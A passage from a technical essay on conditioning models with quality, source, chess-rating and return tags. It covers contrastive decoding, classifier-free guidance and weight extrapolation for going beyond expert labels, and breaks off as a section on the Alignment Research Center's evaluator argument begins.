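The largest gains come from a quality tag. In *Introspective X Training*, a project led by the chipmaker Nvidia, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model with 30 billion parameters grade documents for style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and concision, then give each document an overall grade from 1 to 5. They converted the overall grade into a label from "low" to "high" and put it before the document during training. At test time, they put a label before the question. A model with 7.5 billion parameters, trained from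 scratch this way, averaged 48.7% on eight benchmarks, compared with 43.1% for ordinary training. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it scored 50.2%, compared with 35.8%. Only documents from the math and code collections had labels, and in a similar run these documents made up 15% of the data.

The researchers present this as more efficient training, with up to 2.8 times less computation for the same score. But on the math and coding benchmarks where they also tested the model with the tag left blank, it did about as well as one trained normally. The tags therefore helped almost entirely by letting the user draw out ability that the model didn't otherwise show, which agrees with the finding that coarse quality scores don't speed up learning.

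Some of that ability may be narrow. When Cui and colleagues labeled every document in a general mix, the GSM8K score rose from 29.7% to 68.5%, but the score on MATH, a harder set of problems, barely changed. They point out that the mix contained GSM8K's own training problems. The "high" label may have led the model to answer in the style of those problems, which would raise its GSM8K score but do little for its mathematics in general.

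Quality tags also need data that varies in quality. The gains on fine-tuning data, which people have usually selected with care, were only 0.8 to 1.7 points. For one such dataset, the researchers used the judge to pick the more useful of two examples, and turned many of these comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. This spread the grades out more and added another 0.7 points. The narrow range of FineWeb-Edu's scores may also explain why setting the quality tag gained only 0.4 points there.

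### Who supplies the judgment of quality

Quality tags and source tags both rely on someone's judgment to identify good answers. Quality tags require a judge to grade each example before training, while source tags require no grading, but the deployer must know at test time which source to trust.

Suppose that in the 1,000-question example, a judge marks each answer as good if it matches the judge's belief, and that the student gives its most probable answer.

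| Tag at test time | Right answers |
|---|---|
| "Good", from a judge who believes what novices believe | 60% |
| "Good", from a judge who believes what experts believe | 90% |
| "Good", from a judge who is always right | 90% to 100% |
| Source tag "novice" | 60% |
| Source tag "expert" | 90% |

A judge with a novice's beliefs marks the experts' correct answers to the 300 hard questions as bad, so the student gets those questions right only when asked for *bad* answers. A judge with an expert's beliefs does as well as the expert tag, and marks everyone's wrong answers to the 100 trick questions as good.

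A judge who is always right marks every answer to the trick questions as bad. This is another form of the coverage problem, because the training data then contain no good answers to those questions and the student has to extrapolate. It could switch to "no" because "yes" was marked bad, or it could keep answering "yes". Having such a judge write the labels would be more useful than having it grade them.

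Judges also make random errors, and these matter more when good answers are rare. Suppose the judge knows all the answers the experts know but gives the wrong mark a fraction e of the time. On the hard questions, experts give 20% of the answers, so right answers marked good make up 0.2(1 − e) of all answers, and wrong answers marked good make up 0.8e. Once e exceeds 20%, most answers marked good are wrong, and the student's score drops from 90% to 60%. The expert tag doesn't have this weakness, because it involves no marks.

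Real judges make systematic mistakes too. In one example from Cui and colleagues, a document tries to simplify a fraction without knowing its denominator, and ends by telling the reader to find out what it is. The judge gave the document 4 out of 5 overall and full marks for educational value. The researchers also suspect that the judge mistook conventional, boilerplate programs for good ones, because its criteria covered writing style but not correctness or efficiency. This may be why results on code were uneven. In one run with a more heavily trained model, the tags raised the score on one coding benchmark by 10.3 points and lowered it on another by 4.7.

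Filtering also depends on a judge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, deliberately added errors to the labels a filter relied on and found that the filter worked substantially worse. Errors in quality tags may do less harm, because a document with the wrong grade stays in the training data and the model can still learn from it. But when the user asks for good output, the model will imitate whatever the judge wrongly approved.

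The argument for source tags is that judging a source is easier than judging everything it produced. In the worked example, a deployer who knows the true answers to ten random questions has a 97% chance of seeing the experts beat the novices, because that requires only one hard question among the ten. On the web, judging a small share of sites can cover much of the text. In the data that Gao and colleagues used, the most common 0.2% of websites supplied about 42% of the text. The deployer can also switch sources later if one proves unreliable, whereas correcting a biased judge means grading the data again and retraining the model.

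The argument for quality tags is that good and bad work often come from the same source. For example, Wikipedia contains errors, and experts post on Reddit. Suppose one labeler knows law and another knows medicine. A deployer with source tags has to choose the right labeler for every question. If a competent judge had instead tagged the good answers from both labelers as "good", the deployer could use that one tag for both subjects. Quality tags can also help users who don't know which sources are reliable.

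Castillo and colleagues try to leave more of the choice until after training. They replaced the single good-or-bad mark with 844 features of a text's content and style, extracted automatically from another model's internal activations. Their model receives the features through a separate channel that the prompt cannot alter, and it resisted prompts designed to overrule the user's settings better than comparable open models did. The features give deployers many more ways to describe the text they want, but deployers still need to know which features go with correct answers.

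## Asking for more skill than the data contain

Chess ratings measure how well people play, so developers can easily tell whose moves to trust. They can show a model each player's rating during training, set the rating high afterwards, and measure how strongly the model plays.

In Elo, the usual chess rating system, as in the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Players with equal ratings should each take half the points, and someone who takes 75% is performing about 193 rating points above the opposition. Ratings run from about 500 for beginners to 3000 for the best professionals. A rating of 2500, the usual threshold for a grandmaster, is higher than 99.6% of players' ratings on the website Lichess.

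### A rating as a blend of two vectors

In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Allie on 91 million fast games from Lichess. They sampled the games so that each 100-point rating band was about equally common. Allie reads the moves so far and predicts the next move, how long a human would think about it, and who will win.

A separate tag for every rating would have left few games per tag, and the model would have had no way of knowing that 1500 is closer to 1510 than to 2000. The researchers instead had the model learn two vectors, a "weak" one for a rating of 500 and a "strong" one for 3000. A player rated k gets the blend

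e(k) = γ · weak + (1 − γ) · strong, where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

A rating of 1000 is therefore 80% weak and 20% strong, and 2500 is the reverse. Each game starts with two of these blends, one for each player.

To test whether the tag worked, the researchers put several versions of Allie and an older model on Lichess, where 2,412 people played 7,483 games against them. Most versions of Allie were given the opponent's rating as their own, so if the tag had worked perfectly, they would have scored evenly against everyone. The table gives the strength implied by Allie's results.

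| How Allie chose moves | Rating requested | Strength against 1100-rated players | Strength against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled from its predictions | opponent's | 1134 | 2136 |
| Always played its most probable move | 2500 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Sampled, with a fixed amount of search | opponent's | 1180 | 2318 |
| Sampled, with more search at critical moments | opponent's | 1196 | 2528 |

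Without search, the tag worked well up to a rating of about 2100 and then fell short. Against players above 2400, Allie scored only 11.1%, which puts it about 350 points below the rating requested. The training data did include players that strong, so Allie failed to deliver even skill that was in the data. (The 1799 in the second row means little, because a model that wins nearly every game against weak players could be much stronger than that.)

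According to Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, the versions without search lose pieces in ways that strong players do not. Such errors can decide games even when they are rare. A model that plays like a grandmaster on 98% of its moves and blunders on the other 2% has a 55% chance of blundering at least once in 40 moves. The blunders probably occur because strong players calculate several moves ahead, while Allie without search makes one quick prediction. Setting the tag to 2500 selects whose moves the model predicts, but doesn't give it that player's ability to calculate.

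Search supplies some of the missing calculation. The program tries out continuations, using Allie's move probabilities to decide which to explore and its predictions of the winner to judge where they lead. The best version explored an average of 50 continuations per move, with more in positions where Allie predicted that a human would think for longer. Across the full range of opponents, its strength was off by 49 points on average, compared with 127 without search. Allie had learned both the move probabilities and the predictions from human games, so the improvement came from extra computation and the rules of chess, not from imitating a stronger player. But search also made Allie about 100 points too strong for the weakest opponents.

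Search made Allie nearly 400 points stronger against the best players, but raised the share of human moves it predicted correctly only from 55.7% to 55.9%. A model that imitates experts well on average can therefore still be much weaker than they are.

### Ratings beyond the range of the data

The blending formula can also be applied to ratings that no human has. A request for 3500 gives −0.2 · weak + 1.2 · strong. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues requested only ratings within the range of their data, so their results don't show how Allie would respond to a rating outside it.

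A newer model, Maia-3, uses a wider scale. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) places the weak vector at 0 and the strong one at 5000, which it describes as the level of a chess engine. Maia-3 learned only from human games, so its training data contain no examples of play at 5000. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) points out that the blend still moves along a single straight line. Human games cover only part of that line, so moving the endpoints doesn't help.

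Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of human moves on Allie's test positions without search and with less than a quarter of Allie's parameters. But Allie's results show that a model's accuracy at predicting moves is a poor guide to how strongly it plays at a given setting.

### A rating tag with almost no effect

Putting ratings in the training data doesn't guarantee that a model will use them. *ChessGPT* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on chess games, books and discussions. The players' ratings appeared as ordinary text at the top of each game. The data included 17.5 million games from Lichess, 440,000 by professionals and 3 million between chess engines rated 2800 to 3700.

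The researchers then asked for moves at four levels of skill and scored each move by how often it had led to a win in their data. Random moves score about 50.

| Rating requested | Move score |
|---|---|
| 700–1000 | 59.4 |
| 1200–1500 | 58.9 |
| 1700–2000 | 59.6 |
| 2700–3000 | 59.8 |

The differences are within the margin of error. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model learned one average way of playing because their training method did too little to make it use the ratings.

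Several differences from Allie could explain the contrast. Allie encoded each rating as a blend, which gave the ratings a built-in order, while ChessGPT had to learn what the digits meant. Allie's training games were also balanced across ratings, while most of ChessGPT's Lichess games were by players rated between 1000 and 2000. Finally, Feng and colleagues scored single moves rather than full games, and an average over moves can miss the rare blunders that separate strong players from weak ones. Their result shows that the tag had little effect on the typical move, but full games might have shown a larger effect.

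### What a model still knows at a low rating

When a rating tag does work, it could change the information the model has about a position or only how the model uses it. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Playing Dumb* using Maia-2, the predecessor of Maia-3. Maia-2 has 11 rating settings, from "below 1100" to "2000 and above". They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest setting and finds the best move at the highest.

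Probes trained on Maia-2's activations detected 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to the queen, with about 96% accuracy. A typical probe's accuracy varied by about half a percentage point between skill settings. Like the model that answers as Bob, Maia-2 retains the relevant information when the tag calls for mistakes.

The researchers then retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves. At ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Most of the improvement remained when they trained the layer only on activations from the highest setting.

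This is encouraging for recovering a skilled answer from a model that imitates a weak player. It doesn't show that a model has knowledge beyond its highest setting, because the researchers chose only positions that Maia-2 already gets right at that setting. In the 1800–1999 band, retraining raised the share of best moves that Maia-2 found only slightly, from 89.4% to 91.2%.

Models can also learn to estimate skill without a tag. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained models on games with no ratings. In the larger model, a probe distinguished players below 1550 from players above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. Karvonen then computed the average difference between the model's activations in strong and weak players' games and added it to the activations while the model played. This is a simple case of amplifying a skill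 difference by arithmetic.

Against the chess engine Stockfish at its lowest level, the larger model's win rate rose only from 69.6% to 72.3% in normal games, but from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that started with 20 random moves. The model probably predicted beginner-level play after the random moves because they resembled beginners' moves. Adding the difference corrected this and restored skill the model already had, whereas in normal games there was much less skill to restore.

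### Outplaying every player in the data

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained two chess models on games by players rated no higher than 1000 and 1300, and both models reached about 1500. Their training data also contained only moves and results, not ratings. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not exceed that rating.

The researchers calculated these ratings from 300 games per model against three levels of Stockfish, after measuring the strength of those levels on Lichess. They put level 1 at 1552. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) lists about 1468 for the same level and warns that such figures depend on the hardware, the version and the time allowed. The difference of about 84 points matters little for a gain of about 500 points but is a large part of a gain of 200.

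The models played this well only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how random their choices are. Sampling at temperature τ raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts humans would. As τ approaches 0, it almost always plays the most probable move.

Suppose two players face the same position. Each finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one particular mistake, which is different for each player. A model trained equally on both gives the best move a probability of 40% and each mistake 30%.

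| Temperature | How often the model plays the best move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 90% |
| near 0 | 100% |

This works like a vote in which the best move gets more votes than any single mistake, even though neither player chooses it most of the time. Voting removes mistakes that are less common than the best move, such as one person's bad habits or random lapses. If both players made the same mistake, that mistake would have 60% of the probability and the model would always play it.

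In the real games, most of the benefit of lowering the temperature came from a few positions. For the model capped at 1000, lowering it from 1 to nearly 0 raised the model's chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model capped at 1500 failed to improve because better players make less varied mistakes. They say a 1000-rated player is like a noisy 1500-rated player, but a 1500-rated player is not like a noisy 2000-rated one. Moves did vary less in the datasets with higher caps, but they could measure this only in positions that came up often, which excludes most of the middle of the game.

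Allie's results fit this pattern. Against 2500-rated players, always choosing the most probable move at the 2500 setting gave a strength of 2260, compared with 2136 for sampling at nearly the same setting. That closed about a third of the gap between sampling and 2500, and search closed much more of it.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the ability of human experts. The wider theory by Abreu and colleagues also does not cover the discovery of skills that no labeler had.

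### Asking for a higher score

A rating describes a player's results over many games. Developers can also tag each recorded attempt at a task with the score it achieved, so no separate judge of quality is needed. Chen, Lu and colleagues did this with Atari games and simulated robots in *Decision Transformer* (2021). Before each action, their model received the return, the total reward from that point to the end of the attempt. At test time, the user requests a return, and the program subtracts each reward from that target as the model earns it.

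Even poor data can produce good results this way. In one puzzle, where the player must pick up a key early on to open a door later, random play succeeds 3.1% of the time. A model trained on 1,000 random attempts and asked for success solved it 71.8% of the time, and one trained on 10,000 solved it 94.6% of the time. But some of the random attempts had succeeded, and models that imitated only those did about as well (69.9% and 95.1%), so tagging had little advantage over discarding the failures. On the Atari game Breakout, where data were scarce, the tagged model scored more than twice as much as any model trained on only the best attempts, because it could also learn from the worse ones.

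The model's returns generally rose with the returns requested, and matched them almost perfectly on a few tasks. Chen and colleagues also report success on some Atari games, such as Seaquest, when they requested more than the best return in the data. But the model scored only 2.5 on Seaquest, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional player scores 100. The play it surpassed was therefore very weak, and surpassing weak play is easier than surpassing experts.

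### When no attempt achieved the requested return

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such a model should learn. With unlimited data, its probability of taking action a in situation s, when asked for return g, is

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here β(a | s) is how often action a occurs in situation s in the data. The fraction is how often return g follows that action in that situation, divided by how often it follows the situation in general. Asking for a return therefore reweights the behavior already in the data. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same formula to pursue several goals at once, with a target for each.

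If no attempt achieved return g, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the formula is undefined. As with the "ideal" tag, the training loss is the same whatever the model does when asked for g, so the model's response depends on how the network happens to generalize.

Even a return that does appear in the data can be a bad request if it came from luck. Suppose a safe action always earns 0.9, while a gamble earns 1 with probability 10% and nothing otherwise. Every attempt that earned 1 came from the gamble, so a model asked for 1 always gambles and earns 0.1 on average. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the average return falls short of the request by at most

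ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

where ε is how often the environment behaves unpredictably, α is the share of attempts that achieved the requested return, and H is the number of steps. If nothing is left to chance, ε is zero and the model delivers any return that appears in the data. Chess ratings are less vulnerable to luck because they average over many games.

Sometimes the data contain all the steps of a better attempt, but no single attempt includes them all. Suppose some hikers start at a village, reach a fork and always turn the wrong way, while others start at a farm, reach the same fork and turn toward the summit. The two routes together cover the way from the village to the summit, but no hiker made that trip, so a model asked for it has no complete example to learn from.

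Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a simulated object that had to move around a wall to reach a goal. A simple network given only the current situation usually succeeded. When asked for a return that no attempt from the starting point had achieved, it took the most common action in the data there, which happened to lead to a place from which other attempts had reached the goal. After attempts that started in the wrong direction were added to the data, the network did no better than one trained to imitate the highest-scoring attempts. The Decision Transformer failed even without these added attempts, because its input also includes the earlier steps, and every attempt with the same beginning had missed the goal.

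Dynamic programming, an older family of methods, can in principle solve such problems because it estimates the value of each step separately and can join the start of one attempt to the end of another. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls difficulty with this kind of stitching the central limitation of Decision Transformers, and covers variants designed to overcome it.

Asking for more worked better when the weaker attempts showed how to improve. In another test, the goal was in the middle of an open area, and the data came from an object wandering at random with a drift toward the top right. The return-conditioned models did well when the reward rose steadily as the object got closer to the goal, because even poor attempts showed that closer was better. When a ring of penalties surrounded the goal instead, almost every attempt that reached the goal had a negative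 return, and the models never learned to earn a positive one.

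## Subtracting the novice from the expert

How a student responds to a tag value outside its training data depends on how the network happens to generalize. A developer can avoid relying on this by using only two values that were in the data. The student answers the same question once as a novice and once as an expert. The developer then subtracts the novice's answer from the expert's and adds part of the difference to the expert's answer. If experts are closer to the truth than novices, the result may be closer still.

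### The rule

For a yes/no question, an answer's logit is its log-odds. The expert-minus-novice contrast is

new logit = expert logit + w · (expert logit − novice logit)

where the weight w sets how far past the expert to go. At w = 0 the result is the expert's own prediction. Suppose novices give the true answer with probability 0.3 and experts with probability 0.6. The odds are 0.43 and 1.5, so the experts' odds are 3.5 times the novices'. With w = 1, the rule multiplies the experts' odds by 3.5 once more, which gives odds of 5.25, or a probability of 0.84.

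| Novice's probability for the truth | Expert's | Contrast with w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.38 |

The most promising case is 0.1 for novices and 0.3 for experts. Experts usually get that question wrong, but less often than novices, and the contrast turns their wrong answer into a right one. But the rule doesn't depend on which answer is true. Where experts do worse than novices (0.4 and 0.3), the contrast makes the answer worse still, and with 0.9 and 0.7 it turns an answer that both groups usually get right into a wrong one. A novice who guesses at random doesn't help either, because with w = 1 the rule then just squares the expert's odds, which is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5 and never changes the most probable answer.

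In the 1,000-question example, novices and experts answer the 100 trick questions identically, so the contrast leaves the score at 90%. If experts instead got the trick questions right 30% of the time and novices 10%, any w above about 0.63 would make the right answer more probable than the wrong one, raising the score to 100%.

With more than two possible answers, the rule becomes

new p(y) ∝ expert p(y) · (expert p(y) / novice p(y))ʷ

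and very unlikely answers can cause trouble. Suppose experts give the right answer 60% of the time, a common mistake 39% and an absurd answer 1%, while novices give them 30%, 69.99% and 0.01%. The absurd answer is 100 times as likely from an expert, so with w = 1 its probability jumps from 1% to 41%. The usual remedy is to consider only answers to which the expert gives at least some fraction of the top answer's probability. A fraction of one tenth removes the absurd answer here and leaves the right one at 85%.

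### Where the two predictions come from

Machine-learning researchers have used this rule under several names, mostly with two models in place of two labelers. The version for writing text is called *contrastive decoding*. In *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), the expert is a large language model, such as one with 13 billion parameters, and the novice (or "amateur") is the smallest model of the same family, with 125 million. At each step, the program subtracts the novice's log-probability for each possible next word fragment from the expert's, and picks the fragment with the highest result. *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022) gives the formula, which contains only the difference between the two models. The rule above approaches this formula when w is very large. The method would be unusable without the cutoff for unlikely answers.

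A good amateur model makes the same mistakes as the expert model, but more often. When the researchers used an n-gram model, which predicts from counts of short word sequences, as the amateur, the text got worse because the n-gram model makes so many other errors that its mistakes no longer resemble the expert's.

*Classifier-free guidance*, the image-generation version, needs only one model. The expert is the model's prediction given a description of the picture, and the novice is its prediction without one. Liao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Guidance*, write it as

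guided prediction = g · (prediction with description) + (1 − g) · (prediction without)

which is the contrast with g = w + 1, applied to the model's numerical predictions about the image instead of to logits. They also describe a relative called autoguidance, where the novice is an earlier or smaller version of the model.

The prediction without a description averages over all the descriptions that might have applied. For source tags, that average is the untagged student's blend, so guidance would contrast the expert with all sources, including experts. If novices supply 80% of the labels, the blend of 0.3 and 0.6 is 0.36, and w = 1 gives 0.80 instead of the 0.84 from contrasting the expert with novices alone. Developers make the blend available by hiding the tag in some of the training examples.

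*Weight extrapolation*, or ExPO, applies the arithmetic to the models' weights:

new weights = strong weights + μ · (strong weights − weak weights)

*EpiCoDe* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) credits the idea to Zheng and colleagues and explains it by treating the strong model as a weighted average of the weak model and an unknown, much stronger one. Solving for the unknown model gives the formula, with μ = 1 if the strong model lies halfway between the other two. When the weak and strong models' weights are close, logits change nearly in proportion to weights, so the formula gives almost the same result as contrasting the two models' predictions. In a network with a separate linear output layer for each doctor, the results are exactly the same.

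A student trained with source tags can make both predictions itself. The developer runs it twice on the same question, changing only the tag, and combines the outputs. Maia-2, the chess model that Jiao and colleagues studied, already makes both predictions, so only the subtraction would need to be added. An advantage of using one network is that if the student misreads an X-ray, it probably does so under both tags, so the difference between the two predictions mostly reflects the labelers.

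### Which errors shrink

Tao and colleagues work out what the contrast does to errors. Let δ be a prediction's error, meaning its logit minus the logit of an ideal model. In their theory the ideal model is one that has learned from a very large amount of data, and for a tagged student it would be the ideal labeler. Substituting into the rule gives

new error = (1 + w) · δ(expert) − w · δ(novice)

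If both predictions have the same error δ, the new prediction also has error δ for any w, because (1 + w)δ − wδ = δ.

Now suppose the novice errs in the same direction as the expert but k times as far. The new error is

(1 − w(k − 1)) · δ(expert)

With k = 2, a weight of 0.5 halves the expert's error and a weight of 1 removes it. A weight of 2 produces an error as large as the original but in the opposite direction, and larger weights make the contrast worse than the expert.

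The novice's and expert's errors are rarely so closely aligned. If they are independent, subtracting the novice's errors only adds noise. The variance of the new error is then (1 + w)² + w²k² times the expert's. For k = 2 and w = 1, the variance is 8 times the expert's, which makes the typical error nearly three times as large.

Most real pairs will fall between these extremes. Let ρ be the correlation between the two errors. By the same calculation, a small amount of contrast reduces the typical error only if ρ · k is greater than 1, so the novice has to be a good deal worse than the expert but make similar errors. With k = 2 and ρ = 0.8, the best weight is about 0.33, and it cuts the typical error by only 11%. A weight of 1, which would be perfect if ρ were 1, makes the typical error 26% larger.

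### Tests with two versions of a model

Tao and colleagues tested the theory on models that had too little training data. They fine-tuned four language models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on Chinese law questions, school mathematics and logic puzzles. The expert was the model after two passes through the data and the novice was the same model after one. They trained each model ten times on each subject, for 120 runs in all.

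| Method | Average gain, by model (percentage points) | Runs that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast of predictions | 0.45 to 3.03 | 95 of 120 |
| Weight extrapolation | 0.68 to 1.09 | 102 of 120 |
| Both (EpiCoDe) | 1.03 to 3.85 | 117 of 120 |

EpiCoDe first extrapolates the weights, then contrasts the extrapolated model with the ordinary fine-tuned one. These two models are very similar, so their errors should be too. Using the model from before fine-tuning as the novice instead often gave worse results than using no contrast at all, especially in mathematics. That fits the theory, since a much weaker novice has a larger k but a lower ρ.

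On the law questions, the contrast of predictions alone added 1.4 to 2.0 points on the third of questions that needed the longest answers. It changed the score by −0.2 to +0.5 points on the third that needed the shortest.

These experiments show that the contrast between one training pass and two can point in the direction that more training on the same correct labels would take the model. Going beyond human experts is harder, because more expert labels would only make the model better at imitating the experts.

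*Condition-Contrastive Extrapolation for On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer parallel, since it contrasts a model with itself. The expert prediction came from a model that had read a whole mathematics problem, and the novice prediction came from the same model with one of the problem's conditions masked. In one case, the model had to continue a sentence about a number whose correct value is 100, but a tempting mistake gives 400. With the full problem, the model gave 60% to the digit 4 and 31% to the digit 1. With the condition masked, it gave them 90% and 1%. Both predictions favored the 4, but adding 0.2 times the difference put the 1 ahead, by 49% to 44%.

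Across 200 points in worked solutions, the contrast reduced the share where the model preferred an invalid next step from 27% to 16%. It corrected 23 preferences and made one correct preference wrong. Masking random words of the same length as the relevant condition, instead of the condition itself, reduced the share only to 25.5%. This control, which works like a shuffled-tag control, shows that the gain came from what the novice was missing. Luo and colleagues then used the contrasted predictions to train smaller models, which scored 1.6 to 2.0 points higher on average across six mathematics benchmarks than models trained on the ordinary predictions.

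In that experiment, we know what the novice lacks, and this accounts for nearly all of the difference between the novice's and expert's predictions. Human novices and experts differ in many other ways.

### Gains that peak and then fall

*DexOPD* (Ke, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of increasing w on three specialist image generators. All three were trained from the same base model, which served as the novice. One specialized in following instructions about objects and their positions, another in rendering legible text and the third in making attractive pictures. Automatic scorers judged the images. The last column shows how well the text specialist followed instructions, which was not its specialty.

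| w | Instruction specialist, instructions | Text specialist, legible text | Aesthetic specialist, attractiveness | Text specialist, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.953 | 0.944 | 6.22 | 0.662 |
| 0.4 | 0.958 | 0.958 | 6.35 | 0.591 |
| 0.8 | 0.965 | 0.962 | 6.42 | 0.561 |
| 1.2 | 0.965 | 0.956 | 6.40 | 0.515 |
| 1.6 | 0.964 | 0.954 | 6.28 | 0.470 |
| 2.0 | 0.962 | 0.949 | 6.08 | 0.428 |

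Each specialist's score in its own subject peaks at a weight of around 1 and then declines, as the error formula predicts when the contrast overshoots. By w = 2, the aesthetic specialist scores lower than it does with no contrast, though the other two still score slightly higher.

The text specialist immediately gets worse at following instructions. Training had made it better at text but somewhat worse at composition in some respects, and the contrast amplifies every difference between the specialist and the base model, including the unwanted ones. The same would happen with medical specialists and general doctors. If the specialists know more but also refer more borderline patients out of caution, the contrast would produce better-informed judgments than theirs, but also even more referrals.

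The best weight also varies a lot between tasks. In one set of image-generation results from Liao and colleagues, FID, which measures how far a group of generated images is from real ones, fell from 4.75 without guidance to 1.89 at w = 0.2. It rose to 6.62 at w = 1, which is worse than no guidance. Part of that rise comes from a loss of variety, which matters for a collection of pictures but not for a grader that needs one answer per question.

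### Guidance beyond the training range

In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether guidance lets a model carry out requests outside its training range. They trained small image generators from scratch to draw circles of a requested radius, from 5 to 20 pixels, and then asked for other sizes. A drawing passed if it overlapped almost perfectly with the correct circle, and a radius counted as a success if at least half of its drawings passed.

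To make guidance possible, they trained one model with the radius hidden in 10% of examples. Without guidance, it succeeded up to a radius of 22. Guidance with w up to 3 raised the limit to 24, but at w = 9 and above, accuracy outside the training range stayed below 10%. The ordinary model, which always saw the radius in training, reached 24 without guidance and was more accurate outside the range than the guided model at every setting. At best, guidance made up for the loss from hiding the radius. The experiment covers only one model and one simple skill, but it directly tests whether guidance can go beyond what the data contain.

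When the researchers replaced the number in the tag with a sentence stating it, encoded by a separate language model, accuracy fell from 51.5% to zero on sizes outside the training range and from 96.8% to 13.3% on unseen sizes between the training values. The descriptive tags therefore lost the order that numbers had supplied, at least with that encoder.

The researchers also trained ten models on the same data, from different random starting points, to draw arrows at angles from 45° to 315°. All ten were perfect on the training angles. On the remaining angles, four were right almost every time and the other six between 32% and 63% of the time. The training data didn't determine how a model would respond to new angles, so this varied with the starting point.

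### Contrasting human experts with human novices

A short search found no test that applies the rule to predictions of human experts and human novices, or to two source tags in one student model. The nearest case is Karvonen's chess experiment, but it gave the model the same push toward strong play in every position, while the rule computes a new difference for each question. Fan and colleagues amplified the effect of a single web tag rather than the difference between two tags.

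Maia-2 would be a good model to test this on, since a chess engine can check its moves. The useful positions are the ones Jiao and colleagues left out, where the model blunders even at its highest rating. If the best move is more probable at the highest rating than at the lowest, subtracting the lowest-rating predictions from the highest-rating ones might pick out that move.

With human labels, the coverage problem could make the contrast harmful even when experts are better on every question. Suppose experts labeled only difficult cases. On an easy case, the student might then be 95% sure of the right answer under the novice tag but only 80% sure under the expert tag, because it has never seen an expert label one. The contrast treats the student's uncertainty as doubt among the experts. With w = 1, the probability of the right answer falls to 46%, so the student gets an easy question wrong.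 Until experts have labeled some easy cases too, developers could switch off the contrast wherever the expert tag has few similar examples.

### Choosing the weight without true labels

Developers can't use held-out expert labels to choose how far to go past the experts. A student that imitates the experts perfectly matches their labels best at w = 0, since any other weight moves its predictions away from theirs. If a positive weight matches the labels better, the student hadn't fully learned to imitate the experts, and the contrast is correcting its imitation. Tao and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their weights on 660 to 5,126 questions with known answers, which is more than many developers would have.

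When an answer leads to an action, the outcome can replace a label. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that folds clothes. During training, a "good action" token marked actions that led to better results than expected. Training always hid the token for bad actions and hid it 10% to 50% of the time for good ones, so the model also learned to predict actions without it. At test time, the robot contrasted its predictions with and without the token. This is guidance on a quality tag, with grades that came from the robot's own results.

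Larchenko chose the weight by trial and error during practice. For each attempt, a program picked one of a few values, favoring those that had recently led to successful folds. A geometric check in the simulator determined whether a fold succeeded. The search began with weights up to 1, but the largest value kept performing best, so Larchenko raised the range until the search settled on weights of 6 to 8, far above the best values for images. One possible reason is that training already favored good actions, which would make the difference between the two predictions small.

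The system won the online round of the competition against 61 other teams, folding 79.63% of garments successfully. Larchenko didn't test the final system without guidance, so it's unknown how much guidance contributed.

Ke and colleagues also contrasted a model in training with a running average of its earlier versions, without knowing in advance whether the change between them was an improvement. At w = 0.5, the automatic scorer rated the resulting images less attractive than the model's ordinary ones 60% of the time and more attractive 40% of the time. The method still improved the final model, because the scorer compared images made with several weights for each prompt, and training moved the model toward those that scored better.

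Grading a medical image gives no such immediate feedback. A developer with labels from novices, intermediate labelers and experts could instead contrast the novices with the intermediate labelers and choose the weight w that best predicts the experts' labels. If novices give some answer with probability 0.3, intermediate labelers with probability 0.45 and experts with probability 0.6, w is about 0.94. Using the same weight to go past the experts assumes that the step from expert to truth resembles the step from intermediate to expert. This assumption fails on questions where experts make the same mistake as everyone else.

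A few dozen clean labels would be a better guide, since there is only one number to set. They should include questions that experts find hard, because the contrast can improve little on the rest. Without any outside check, a small weight is better according to the error formula. A cap on how far the contrast can move any one answer limits the damage when the direction is wrong. Luo and colleagues used a weight of 0.2 and a cap that kept the contrast from multiplying or dividing any answer's relative weight by more than about 2.7.

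## The Alignment Research Center's argument about ever better evaluators

Labels from novices and experts give a developer only one step to extrapolate from. A series of labelers, each more careful than the last, would give more steps, and the student might extrapolate from them to the true answers. Several people proposed this in early 2022, when the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to train a direct translator rather than a human simulator.

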